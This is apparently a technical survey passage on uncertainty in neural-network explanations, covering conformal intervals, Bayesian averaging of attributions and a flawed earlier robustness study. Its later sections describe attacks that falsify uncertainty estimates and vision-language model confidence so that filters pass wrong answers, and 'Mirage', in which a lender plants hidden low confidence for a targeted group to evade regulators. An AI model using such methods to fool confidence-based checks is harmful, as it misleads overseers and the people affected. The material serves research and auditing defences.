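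A Laplace approximation samples only near one trained solution, so its uncertainty bands leave out much of the disagreement between separately trained networks. When Chen, Yu and Muttaqi added strong random noise to the voltage, accuracy fell from 98% to 12%, but these bands widened on average by only a third, from 0.117 to 0.155. On real recordings, which differ from the simulated training data, the bands were almost twice as wide as on simulated waveforms.

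A narrow uncertainty band does not always mean that an explanation is reliable. *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) combined several ways of sampling networks with several explanation methods and found low uncertainty for guided backpropagation. That may only be because its maps depend little on the trained weights. A method that gave the same explanation for every model would have no uncertainty by this measure. The spread across models is informative only if the method is faithful enough that its explanations change when the basis for the model's predictions changes.

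If the explanation method also uses random queries, as LIME does, two kinds of uncertainty are mixed. The *Unified Framework* paper separates them with a standard identity:

total variance = variance of the average attribution across models + average query noise within a model

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.04 across models and 0.03 from the queries, which gives a total of 0.05. Unlimited queries would reduce the total to 0.04, and only better knowledge of the weights could reduce it further.

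### An interval for the best model's explanation

Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, want an interval that contains the explanation of the best possible model, which nobody knows. They assume that this model matches the real process that produced the data. Conformal prediction normally needs past cases with known answers, but here there are no past cases in which the true explanation is known, so they create artificial ones:

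1. Train a model on the real data and explain it.
2. Draw an artificial "true" model from a prior distribution.
3. Keep the real inputs, but replace their outcomes with ones generated by the artificial model.
4. Train a new model on this artificial dataset in the usual way, and measure the distance between its explanation and that of the artificial true model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, say 100 times, and sort the distances.

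For 95% coverage, the method takes the 96th smallest distance, τ, and returns every explanation within τ of the real model's explanation. If the real process was itself a draw from the prior, its distance is exchangeable with the 100 artificial ones, so it is no larger than τ with probability at least 96/101. With C for the returned set and φ(f) for the explanation of the true model f, the guarantee is

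P(φ(f) ∈ C) ≥ 0.95, on average over true models f drawn from the prior

This is weaker than a Bayesian credible interval, which would hold given the bank's actual data. When the method uses a plain distance, the real outcomes affect only the centre of the interval. Its width depends on the inputs, the prior and the training method, so surprising outcomes do not widen it.

The researchers tested the method on artificial data with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They drew 100 true linear models, generated 100 examples from each, and checked how often the intervals contained the true Shapley values. They compared it with three alternatives:

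| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting the model | 51% | 0.25 |
| All models with nearly the lowest error | 100% | 3.93 |
| Exact Bayesian posterior | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

Refitting gave narrow intervals that missed the true value half the time, probably because the fitting method, ridge regression, tends to give nearly identical features similar weights, so all the refitted models share the same error.

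When the true models' average differed from the one the prior assumed, the Bayesian method's coverage dropped to 75%, but the conformal method's rose to 99%. The conformal result is encouraging, but the method's guarantee does not cover a wrong prior. The test also did not make the prior wrong about the average difference between the two correlated features' weights, which is the quantity the data determine least. That average stayed at zero, as the prior assumed.

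Marx and colleagues concede that a meaningful prior is hard to choose for a neural network. On MNIST, the width of the intervals for pixel attributions became negligible with 10,000 training examples. This may not hold for other tasks, since the ECG networks of Arends and colleagues were trained on far more data and still disagreed. The strength of the conclusions varied across eight tabular datasets. Engine displacement, horsepower and weight clearly mattered for predicting a car's fuel consumption, but the intervals for a protein dataset supported hardly any conclusions.

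### Why average coverage does not stop an attacker

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, examine how far conformal guarantees can apply to individuals. For an input X with outcome Y, the usual guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

on average over all inputs. Conditional coverage requires the same probability at almost every single input x:

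P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

For example, a doctor's 95% intervals for the effect of a drug could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still be right for 95% of patients overall, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

An earlier theorem states that if a method guarantees conditional coverage for every possible data distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that does not recur exactly. An interval must be finite to be useful here. The theorem holds because, without further assumptions, we can't rule out an abrupt change in outcomes at exactly the input of interest, where there may be no past cases.

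A weaker requirement is coverage within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. The simplest way to meet it is to miss at most αδ of all cases. Even if all the misses fall in one group of size δ, the miss rate there is at most αδ/δ = α. To guarantee 95% coverage in every group of at least 10%, the overall coverage must be 99.5%. For every group of at least 0.1%, it must be 99.995%, which usually requires very wide intervals. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

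Finite intervals become possible if the groups are restricted in advance, for example to people similar to a given patient. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions a different approach, which achieves approximate conditional coverage if the errors follow a mixture distribution.

These results concern predicted outcomes, but average coverage has the same weakness for explanations. Suppose we calibrate a 90% interval for a network's gradient on ordinary inputs, and 1% of them lie close to a crease where the gradient flips. The interval can be wrong for all of that 1% and still meet its 90% target, which allows misses on 10% of inputs. An attacker can also move an input to the crease. That input is no longer exchangeable with the calibration inputs, so even the average guarantee does not apply to it.

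Marx and colleagues' guarantee averages over possible true models instead of inputs, so it holds for any applicant chosen in advance. But if the bank computes 95% intervals for 1,000 applicants, up to 50 of them may be wrong on average, and the guarantee does not hold for an applicant someone picks by searching for errors.

None of the experiments by Marx and colleagues or in the two 2026 voltage papers tested deliberate manipulation. The closest was a fixed distortion in the *Unified Framework* paper, which made the voltage 5% larger or smaller. For the seven kinds of disturbance that are hard to locate, this changed roughly a third of the most important moments in the ensemble's average map. An attacker who searched for the worst distortion could probably change more of them. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) studies how attacks affect average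 attributions, but not how they affect the error bars.

### Explaining why a model is uncertain

The reverse task is to find which features make a prediction uncertain. Some methods apply an ordinary attribution method to an uncertainty score, such as a second network output that estimates the variance. Others explain each member of an ensemble separately and report how much each feature's attribution varies. If the attributions are complete and the baseline's score is the same for every member, then

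variance of the prediction = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(φᵢ, φⱼ)

because the attributions of each member add up to its prediction minus a constant. The sum runs over all pairs of features and includes each feature's own variance.

When predictions disagree, complete attributions must disagree too. This partly explains a result in Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues' *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*. On census data, exact Shapley values varied more than five times as much for people on whom an ensemble's predictions disagreed unusually strongly. SmoothGrad attributions did not vary more for these people.

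Attributions can be uncertain even when the score is certain, as the earlier tax example shows. With a baseline of zero, our applicant's income and tax attributions each have a variance of 3.45, and their covariance is −3.45, so the variance of their sum is zero. A method that reports only the individual variances would make income and tax look like large sources of uncertainty in a score that has none.

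Many of the earlier limits still hold when an ordinary explanation method is applied to an uncertainty score, because the score is also a function of the input. A builder could add a multiple of 0.4 × income − tax to the output that estimates the variance. This would change the explanation of the uncertainty without changing the estimate for any real applicant. If the uncertainty can vary freely between a user's input and the baseline, she may also be unable to tell from SHAP or Integrated Gradients whether a small change to her input would make the model more certain.

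The recourse theorem also applies to explanations of uncertainty. Suppose the training data lie near x = −10 and x = 10, and the uncertainty between them is 100 − x². A user who can move by 2 and wants to reduce the uncertainty by at least 1 faces the same problem as the user on the parabola, so no continuous attribution can give every user a useful direction to move in.

Explanations of uncertainty can even be fragile where explanations of the prediction are perfectly stable. If every member of an ensemble is linear, each has a constant gradient, but the Hessian of their variance is

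H = 2 × (covariance matrix of the members' gradients)

The more the ensemble members disagree about the features, the faster the explanation of their disagreement can change. Keeping each network's curvature low is therefore not enough to make that explanation robust.

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* evaluates methods that report the variance of each feature's attribution. It uses eight metrics on a table of wine measurements with 11 features and on MNIST, with 100 test cases in each of five rounds. These are some of the wine results with dropout:

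| Attribution method | Evenness (at most 2.40) | Same ranking when repeated (1 is best) | Sensitivity to input changes (lower is better) | Response to an unusual value (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1.72 | 0.96 | 24.1 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.70 | 0.97 | 25.9 | 0.72 |
| SHAP | 2.38 | 0.01 | 4.5 | −0.50 |
| LIME | 2.36 | 0.13 | 510.4 | −2.01 |

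The last column measures how far a feature moves up the ranking when someone sets it to an extreme value. SHAP and LIME do badly here because their random queries add noise to every feature's variance. Yet SHAP appears the least sensitive to changes in the input, probably because its attributions are almost equal for all 11 features, close to the maximum evenness of 2.40. An almost constant explanation scores well on robustness even though its ranking of the features is essentially random.

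The sensitivity test was not an attack either, because it used 50 random perturbations of each input and kept those that barely changed the uncertainty. A few extreme cases dominate its averages, and the ranking of the methods varied greatly from one wine to another. On MNIST, every method failed the test with unusual values. Inverting the colours of a patch usually moved it down the uncertainty ranking, although the paper suggests that the choice of perturbation may partly explain this.

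## Averaging explanations over a Bayesian neural network

One can average the sampled attributions of a Bayesian neural network into a single explanation instead of reporting how much they vary. In *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Carbone, Sanguinetti and Bortolussi found that averaging makes explanations harder to manipulate, but a later study found serious errors in similar experiments by the same group.

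### A crease in a different place for each model

The earlier example of max(x₁, x₂) shows how averaging could help. Suppose the posterior consists of many versions of this function,

f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂ − t)

where t follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Each version has a crease where x₁ − x₂ = t. Its gradient is (1, 0) on one side of the crease and (0, 1) on the other. The version with t = 0 is exactly max(x₁, x₂), so its gradient flips when x₁ − x₂ moves from 0.001 to −0.001.

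The averaged gradient is (p, 1 − p), where p is the share of versions with t below x₁ − x₂. How much it changes depends on s:

| Standard deviation of t | p at x₁ − x₂ = 0.001 | p at x₁ − x₂ = −0.001 | Disagreement among versions at 0.001 (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (single model) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.504 | 0.496 | 0.50 |

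When s is 0.1, only 0.8% of the versions have a crease between the two inputs, so each entry of the averaged gradient changes by 0.008. When s is 0.0001, nearly all of them do, and the average flips just as a single gradient would. The protection therefore comes from the spread of the posterior. In terms of the earlier curvature bound, averaging reduces the largest Hessian norm to about 0.8/s.

The versions also disagree most at x₁ − x₂ = 0, where the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) flips. Their disagreement could therefore reveal a fragile explanation, but only if the posterior is wide enough. With s = 0.0001, the versions agree almost perfectly at x₁ − x₂ = 0.001, although nearly all their gradients flip before x₁ − x₂ falls to −0.001.

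### The experiments of 2021

Carbone and colleagues compared ordinary and Bayesian networks of the same design on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They approximated the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and with variational inference. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a long walk through the space of weights and, given enough steps, samples from the exact posterior. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, which takes less computation. They computed explanations with layer-wise relevance propagation and averaged them over 10, 50 or 100 sampled networks.

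The main attacks targeted the network's prediction. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increases the network's error, and projected gradient descent repeats this in smaller steps. Each pixel could change by at most 0.25. For 500 test images from each dataset, the researchers measured what share of the most relevant pixels were still among the most relevant after the attack.

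In ordinary networks this share was very low, especially for the top 10 pixels, even when the prediction hardly changed. In Bayesian networks it was close to 1 and rose with the number of sampled networks. In one MNIST example, 58% of the top 100 pixels remained in the top 100 for the ordinary network and 93% for the Bayesian one. The paper's final version, from 2022, has a less striking example. Of the top 30% of pixels, 46% remained there for the ordinary network and 68% for the Bayesian one, compared with the 30% expected by chance. The final version also reports a modest gain on CIFAR-10.

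The final version adds attacks on the explanation itself, including the 2019 attack that makes the explanation resemble a chosen target map. Bayesian explanations were again more stable, but each attack ran for only 10 steps, compared with 300 in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments. The paper does not specify whether these attacks targeted the averaged explanation or a single network's explanation.

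### An error in earlier experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the tests on explanations. The closest thing to a replication is *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024), which re-examined a 2020 paper by Carbone's group. That paper had reported that the predictions of Bayesian networks resist the same two attacks. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST, the reported accuracy under projected gradient descent was 97.0%, but it fell to 2.19% after Feng and colleagues corrected the paper's errors.

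The original code averaged the gradients of the errors of the sampled networks, whereas a stronger attack uses the gradient of the error of the averaged prediction. Numerical problems also turned many of the gradients into zeros, and an attack that follows the sign of the gradient does not change the image when the gradient is zero.

The 2021 paper on explanations defines its attack with the same averaged gradients. If the same numerical problem occurred there, many of the supposedly attacked images were unchanged or had only random noise added, so their explanations would look stable. This could also account for why Carbone and colleagues found that, in Bayesian networks, explanations were more stable on images whose predictions were more stable. They take this correlation as evidence that the attacks that still succeed follow directions in which the data actually vary.

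Feng and colleagues did not test explanations, so we are inferring this problem from the shared formula. The later attacks on the explanation follow a different gradient, so this error may not affect them. But the near-perfect scores under attacks on the prediction are weak evidence until someone repeats the tests with a corrected attack.

Even taken at face value, the experiments support only part of what the example with creases suggests. They show that explanations are more stable after averaging, but they do not vary the spread of the posterior, so they cannot show that it causes the added stability. They also do not test whether the sampled networks disagree most where a single explanation is fragile.

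### Why slopes away from the data might cancel

Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theory behind the experiments. It describes an infinitely wide network that has seen unlimited data and fits the true function perfectly on the data manifold. The data then determine the network's slope along the manifold but not its slope away from it. Carbone and colleagues show that every such network has a counterpart with the same outputs on the manifold and the opposite slopes away from it. They also assume an uninformative prior, so that the posterior favours neither network. The slopes away from the manifold then cancel on average:

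E[∇⊥f(x, w)] = 0 for every x on the data manifold

Here ∇⊥f is the part of the gradient perpendicular to the manifold, and the average is over the posterior for the weights w.

In the income and tax example, the counterpart of 0.1 × income is roughly 0.072 × income + 0.069 × tax, and both functions give each real applicant the same score. Averaging them gives weights of 0.086 on income and 0.034 on tax, the same as the projected gradient. Posterior averaging could therefore have the same effect as projection without an explicit estimate of the manifold. In this theorem, an explanation is useful if it matches the true function's slope along the manifold. A form letter generally would not match it.

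The result depends heavily on the prior. If the analyst in that example had expected an income weight of 1 instead of 0, the average weights after unlimited data would be 0.224 for income and −0.310 for tax, so the explanation would reflect her expectation as well as the data. Even a flat prior may not make the slopes cancel. The proof pairs each network with a counterpart, but their slopes cancel only if the two kinds of network take up equal volumes in the space of weights.

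The theorem also does not bound how quickly the averaged gradient changes as an attacker moves an input. With unlimited data, the posterior has no spread along the manifold, so averaging no longer smooths the gradient there. If the data cover the whole plane in the example with creases, s shrinks towards zero and the averaged gradient flips again. Averaging can therefore remove arbitrary slopes away from the data, but it cannot smooth sharp bends that the data firmly support.

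### When the posterior is too narrow

*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) offers better evidence that spread in the weights stabilises explanations. The method multiplies each weight of a trained network by random noise centred on 1 and averages the resulting explanations. The paper recommends enough noise to reduce the network's accuracy advantage over guessing by about 5%.

On 256 images of digits pasted onto photographs, adding noise to the weights reduced the gradient's sensitivity to small input changes from 0.076 to 0.022. SmoothGrad, which adds noise to the input instead, reduced it only to 0.059, and combining the two reduced it to 0.015. With weight noise alone, a measure of faithfulness rose from 0.34 to 0.36, so the explanations did not become more stable by reflecting the model less. However, the test did not include a deliberate attack.

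Bykov and colleagues add more spread than the posterior has. This may protect the explanation, but the spread no longer measures how uncertain the weights are. A well-calibrated posterior can be too narrow to protect the explanation. For example, if the data determine t to within 0.0001, the correct standard deviation is 0.0001, and the averaged gradient still flips.

The approximations used in practice, such as dropout and Laplace, may be narrower still. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is more accurate, but Feng and colleagues note that it is limited in practice to networks with a few hundred thousand weights.

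A wider posterior does not rule out an attack on the average either. In the example with s = 0.1, changing the input from (1.1, 1) to (1, 1.1) changes the averaged gradient from (0.84, 0.16) to (0.16, 0.84) without changing the averaged output. The attacker has to change the input by about as much as the posterior's spread, so averaging helps only if a change that large would be noticed. Averaging over many networks need not add much computation to the attacker's search. When Feng and colleagues attacked predictions averaged over 100 sampled networks, they needed only 10 samples at each step of the search.

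### Which model the average explains

As with SHAP, the averaged explanation can be an exact explanation of the averaged model. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* proves this for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and the simplest form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in ReLU networks. The proof does not cover the LRP variant used in the 2021 experiments, which adds a small constant to its denominators.

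The averaged explanation is therefore faithful if the system also predicts with the average. It may mislead if the bank deploys a single network and averages only to produce explanations, just as a smoothed gradient misdescribes max(x₁, x₂). Carbone notes in her thesis, *Robustness and Interpretability of Neural Networks' Predictions under Adversarial Attacks*, that each sampled network remains vulnerable to attack even when the average is robust, so deploying just one would lose that protection.

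An average can also hide different reasons for the same prediction. Chen and colleagues show three sampled networks that correctly identify a voltage disturbance as a combination of a sag and flicker. The networks rely on the sag, the flicker or both. For a picture of trousers, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* sorted the sampled explanations into seven groups with visibly different patterns. Reporting the groups separately would keep this information, just as listing several recourse options does.

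Averaging doesn't necessarily make an explanation less useful for locating the relevant part of an image. On another set of digits pasted onto photographs, 85% of the positive attribution fell on the digit for a Laplace approximation, with or without averaging. For dropout, the share was 91% with averaging and 92% without. A different study, *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023), found that on medical images the plain gradient consistently explained one kind of Bayesian network better than it explained other networks. Neither result concerns manipulation.

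### Averaging over inputs or methods instead

SmoothGrad can produce exactly the same explanation as posterior averaging in the example with creases. Adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.07 to both features of max(x₁, x₂) has the same effect as s = 0.1. But a SmoothGrad user chooses the spread, and it stays the same however much training data there is, so the earlier Lipschitz bound applies. The spread of a posterior depends on the data and the prior, so such a bound requires a proof that the spread stays above some minimum.

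SmoothGrad also works on a single deployed network, but its average still describes a smoothed version of that network. Dombrowski and colleagues note that averaging over inputs makes explanations harder to manipulate but not completely safe. Generating many explanations also takes a lot of compute, as *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) points out, whether the samples come from nearby inputs or different weights.

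Rieger and Hansen (2020) average over explanation methods instead in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*. They scale the maps from the gradient, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation so that each map's entries sum to one, then average the maps. They tested this on VGG-16 with 100 images, against an attacker who knew the weights and the explanation methods and directly targeted the average.

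The attack raised the correlation between the explanation and its target by 0.54 for the averaged explanation and by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods. In another test, the attacker tried to remove all relevance from the centre of the image. The averaged explanation kept 14% of the original relevance there, while single methods kept 1% to 6%. These results are stronger evidence about deliberate attacks than the 2021 Bayesian experiments provide.

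The comparison is not quite equal, however, because in the first test the attack on the average changed the images less. Its mean squared change was 0.0013, compared with 0.0027 to 0.0110 for single methods. Rieger and Hansen interpret this as further evidence of robustness, but a test with a fixed limit on the change would show whether a stronger attack could do better. Their attacker also could not alter the model's weights, so the results do not show that averaging prevents a lender from hiding discrimination by manipulating the model. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) also merges several methods, to flag inputs whose explanations are unstable, but leaves tests against attacks to future work.

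Rieger and Hansen justify averaging by assuming that each input has a true explanation. An explanation is then useful if it is close to the true one, and its error is the squared distance between them. For any set of methods,

average error of the methods = error of their average + spread of the methods around their average

The average therefore has a smaller squared error than the methods do on average, unless they all agree, but its error can still be larger than that of the best method. For example, if the true attribution is 0 and two methods return 0 and 1, their average squared error is 0.5 and the squared error of their average is 0.25, but the first method has no error.

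They call the spread between methods epistemic uncertainty, but methods can disagree even when the model is fully known. For our loan applicant, the gradient for her balance is +0.05, while Integrated Gradients gives −0.27 relative to a typical applicant. Both numbers are correct for the bank's formula. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in her balance, while Integrated Gradients measures how much her balance contributes to the difference between her output and the typical applicant's. More data would therefore not bring the two numbers closer together, and their average would measure neither quantity.

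## Uncertainty as a warning signal, and its own manipulation

A system can also use uncertainty to decide whether to explain a prediction at all. In July 2025, *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* proposed that when a prediction's epistemic uncertainty is high, the system should withhold the explanation and tell the user that the model lacks training on cases like hers. Otherwise, she receives a counterfactual if aleatoric uncertainty is high and SHAP attributions if it is low.

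Explanations are withheld where data are scarce because they would describe behaviour that the data hardly shaped. High aleatoric uncertainty means that the classes overlap near the user, so an example with a different outcome is probably close and a counterfactual requires little change from her. Attributions should be steadier where the classes are well separated.

### Testing the rule

The rule needs a separate number for each kind of uncertainty. An ensemble can provide both through entropy, which for two classes runs from 0 bits for a certain prediction to 1 bit for even odds:

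epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

The average entropy of the members' predictions measures aleatoric uncertainty. If two models both give an applicant a 50% chance of repaying, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average prediction is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but each model's entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. The paper also tests measures based on an input's nearest training examples and on its distance from the centre of each class.

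The main experiments used ten small tabular datasets and a classifier that takes a vote among the seven nearest training examples. The counterfactual was the nearest training example with a different label. Under the nearest-example measure, higher aleatoric uncertainty was associated with closer counterfactuals on all ten datasets, with rank correlations from −0.45 to −0.89. The correlations were weaker under the ensemble measure, and on two datasets they were positive.

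To test SHAP, the researchers drew 30 random points close to each input and measured instability as the largest change in the attribution relative to the change in the input. With the nearest-example measure, the correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and instability ranged from −0.31 to 0.68. Removing the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty raised the lowest correlation to −0.05, and on a wine dataset the correlation rose from −0.31 to 0.52. With the ensemble measure, the same step lowered the correlation on five of the ten datasets.

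These tests used natural noise and did not search for the worst nearby point. They also did not require the prediction to stay the same, so some of the instability may reflect real changes in the model's output. The counterfactual test measured how much a user must change, but did not check whether similar users get similar advice.

The evidence for withholding explanations is weaker. For one tabular dataset and for MNIST, the paper plots how many explanations each threshold would reject, then examines the most uncertain case in each dataset. Both cases were clearly unusual, and their explanations made little sense. But the paper does not compare the stability of the kept and withheld explanations.

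### Confident predictions with poor explanations

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether uncertainty identifies bad explanations. An explanation counted as good if it was faithful, stable and plausible, where plausible meant agreeing with a list of features known to matter. The researchers scored each explanation in several ways and calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

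| Score | Breast cancer | Sleep stages | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the prediction | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Closeness to the training data | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on labelled explanations | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

On the sleep data, more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. Closeness to the training data, which is nearer than confidence to what epistemic uncertainty measures, predicted explanation quality only slightly better than guessing. The trained classifier had an advantage because its inputs included the faithfulness and stability scores that helped define a good explanation. Uncertainty estimates also aren't designed to predict plausibility, so the low scores do not show that uncertainty is useless for finding unstable explanations.

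A more basic problem is that the rule uses the uncertainty of the prediction. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) shows that the best way to reject predictions on epistemic grounds is to reject when the expected regret, the extra error relative to the best possible predictor, exceeds the cost of rejecting. If an applicant is known to have a 50% chance of repaying, every predictor is wrong half the time and the regret is zero. If her chance is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, a guess is still wrong half the time, but the best predictor would be wrong only 10% of the time, so the regret is 0.4. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the system should reject only in the second case.

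In the income and tax example, the regret is zero because the score is certain and only the division of credit between income and tax is uncertain. A rule based on the prediction's uncertainty would therefore release this explanation, but a rule based on how much the attributions vary across plausible models would withhold it.

### Attacks that leave the answer alone

An attacker can also change the uncertainty estimate. Researchers once hoped that high uncertainty would expose manipulated inputs. One detector based on Monte Carlo dropout caught 96% of them on CIFAR-10 with a 1% false-alarm rate, but a later attack that also reduced the uncertainty evaded it 98% of the time. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) recount this history in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* and consider an attacker who wants only to falsify the uncertainty. Lowering it makes a system accept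 cases that a person should check, and raising it overloads people with needless checks.

In experiments, attacks designed to lower uncertainty worked against dropout, ensembles and a distance-based method. The attacks aimed purely at uncertainty did not reduce accuracy. Ensembles, which had only five members, were the least robust. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, the strongest attacks made the models reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what a warning signal should do.

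Adversarial training is the standard defence against attacks on predictions. It trains a network on inputs that an attacker has altered to cause errors. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, asked whether it also protects uncertainty estimates. For two classes and under idealised assumptions, they prove that if the true probability of a class is z and an attacker can shift the prediction by β, the trained network predicts

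α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the network predicts 0.82. It is underconfident, so an attacker must shift its prediction further to make it look certain.

The researchers then measured the gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker could produce for each image, using 23 adversarially trained networks. Excluding one network whose result they consider unreliable, the average gap on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, compared with a maximum possible entropy of 2.30. Six of the networks also had to distinguish familiar images from images of new classes. Under attack, AUROC fell from above 0.8 to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of them, and from 0.84 to 0.35 for the sixth. Adversarial training therefore helps, but how much varies greatly between networks.

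A small gap doesn't mean that the uncertainty estimates are useful, because a network that reports the same uncertainty for every image has a gap of zero. Robust explanations have the same weakness when they aren't also required to be useful. The network with the gap of 0.34 was also the most underconfident on ordinary images, where its confidence was about 0.39 below its accuracy. The study covers only entropy because few adversarially trained networks provide an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

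The uncertainty estimates of Bayesian neural networks can also be manipulated, although Carbone and colleagues had found their averaged explanations harder to manipulate. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) tests a small network trained on MNIST digits. The network normally gave low entropy to digits and high entropy to unfamiliar images of letters. Small perturbations raised the entropy of the digits and lowered that of the letters until the two were almost indistinguishable. The attack defeated selective prediction, in which a system answers only the cases with the lowest uncertainty. Before the attack, those cases were mostly digits and accuracy was high. Afterwards, accuracy dropped sharply regardless of how many cases the system answered.

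Lowering uncertainty was harder than raising it, and the two are different kinds of failure. In a simpler model with only ten training examples, the attack raised uncertainty mostly by moving inputs away from the data, so the higher estimates were correct for the altered inputs, just as a gradient can be correct on both sides of a crease. But a slightly perturbed letter is still a letter, so low uncertainty about it is an error.

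The most severe results come from models that answer questions about images. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels and required every character of the answer to stay the same. They measured confidence in seven ways, including the probability of the answer's words and classifiers applied to the model's internal activations.

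Suppose the model is right about one image with confidence 0.8 and wrong about another with confidence 0.5. If an attacker can move the first confidence anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9 and the second anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, they can lower the right answer's confidence to 0.4 and raise the wrong one's to 0.7. Across four models and three sets of questions, attacks of this kind made confidence worse than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones in 83 of 84 cases. The median AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83 before the attack and at most 0.09 afterwards.

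These attackers knew which answers were right, but others who only assumed that confident answers were right still reduced the AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two measures tested. In one test, a filter set to let through 10% of wrong answers accepted, under attack, up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. After adjusting for how often the models err, the researchers found that a system with the filter could be less accurate than one that accepted every answer.

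Training the classifiers to resist the attack made them less informative about whether an answer was right. Reading confidence from a separate model helped only while the attacker had no access to that model. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not attack methods that compare several sampled answers, so those methods may be harder to attack. Similar attacks exist for other kinds of data. For instance, *The Confidence Trap* (2026) alters a network's confidence about items in a graph without changing their predicted labels.

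### A lender that pretends to be unsure

A model's builder can also falsify the model's uncertainty. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid a certain group without openly refusing its members. The lender makes its model give low confidence for these applicants, then sends them into a long review that many will abandon. Regulators see few refusals, and the model's predictions remain accurate.

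A classifier's confidence depends on the gaps between its raw scores. If the scores for "repays" and "defaults" are 3 and 0, the confidence is 0.95. Adding 2.6 to the second score reduces the confidence to 0.60, but the classifier still predicts "repays". Rabanser and colleagues show how to add neurons that make such a change only when an applicant's features fall within chosen ranges. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so the change has to build up across a thin band at the edge of those ranges.

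Their practical attack, called Mirage, trains the model normally outside the targeted group. Inside it, the training target gives the true label a probability of

ε + (1 − ε)/C

where C is the number of classes and ε is a small number chosen by the builder. The other labels share the rest equally. With two classes and ε = 0.2, the target is 0.60 for the true label and 0.40 for the other. The attack barely changed the accuracy within each targeted group:

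| Dataset | Targeted group | Accuracy in the group, before → after | Average calibration error, before → after | Error in the affected confidence bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Under 35, low credit score, home improvement loan | 93.6% → 93.7% | 0.009 → 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Census income | Married, in a professional job | 76.3% → 76.3% | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Faces (age) | White men | 61.7% → 61.8% | 0.067 → 0.173 | 0.33 |
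| CIFAR-100 | Willow trees | 92.0% → 92.2% | 0.066 → 0.182 | 0.58 |

Checking calibration reveals the attack, because a model that assigns 60% confidence to predictions that are right 94% of the time is underconfident. In the loan data, however, the calibration error in the affected bin was only 0.11, probably because the bin also contained applicants for whom the model's uncertainty was genuine.

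An auditor could measure this with a copy of the model, but lenders want to keep their models secret. The proposed remedy uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender first commits to one model, which it cannot later replace. The lender then proves, for each case in a reference dataset, that the reported confidence is what the committed model computes. Finally, it proves that the calibration error in every confidence bin is below a public limit, and the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

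The proof took 0.42 seconds per reference case for the loan model, or seven minutes for 1,000 cases. It took 333 seconds per case for the model that estimates age from faces, so 1,000 cases would take almost four days.

The audit can detect a model whose confidence is wrong on the reference data, but it cannot establish why. A model that is merely poorly calibrated also fails the test, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as grounds for investigation rather than proof of intent. The reference data must also include enough members of the targeted group, and detection got worse on every dataset as the researchers removed those members. This could be a serious obstacle in lending, where a bank learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. Driving a group away therefore also reduces the data that could expose the practice.

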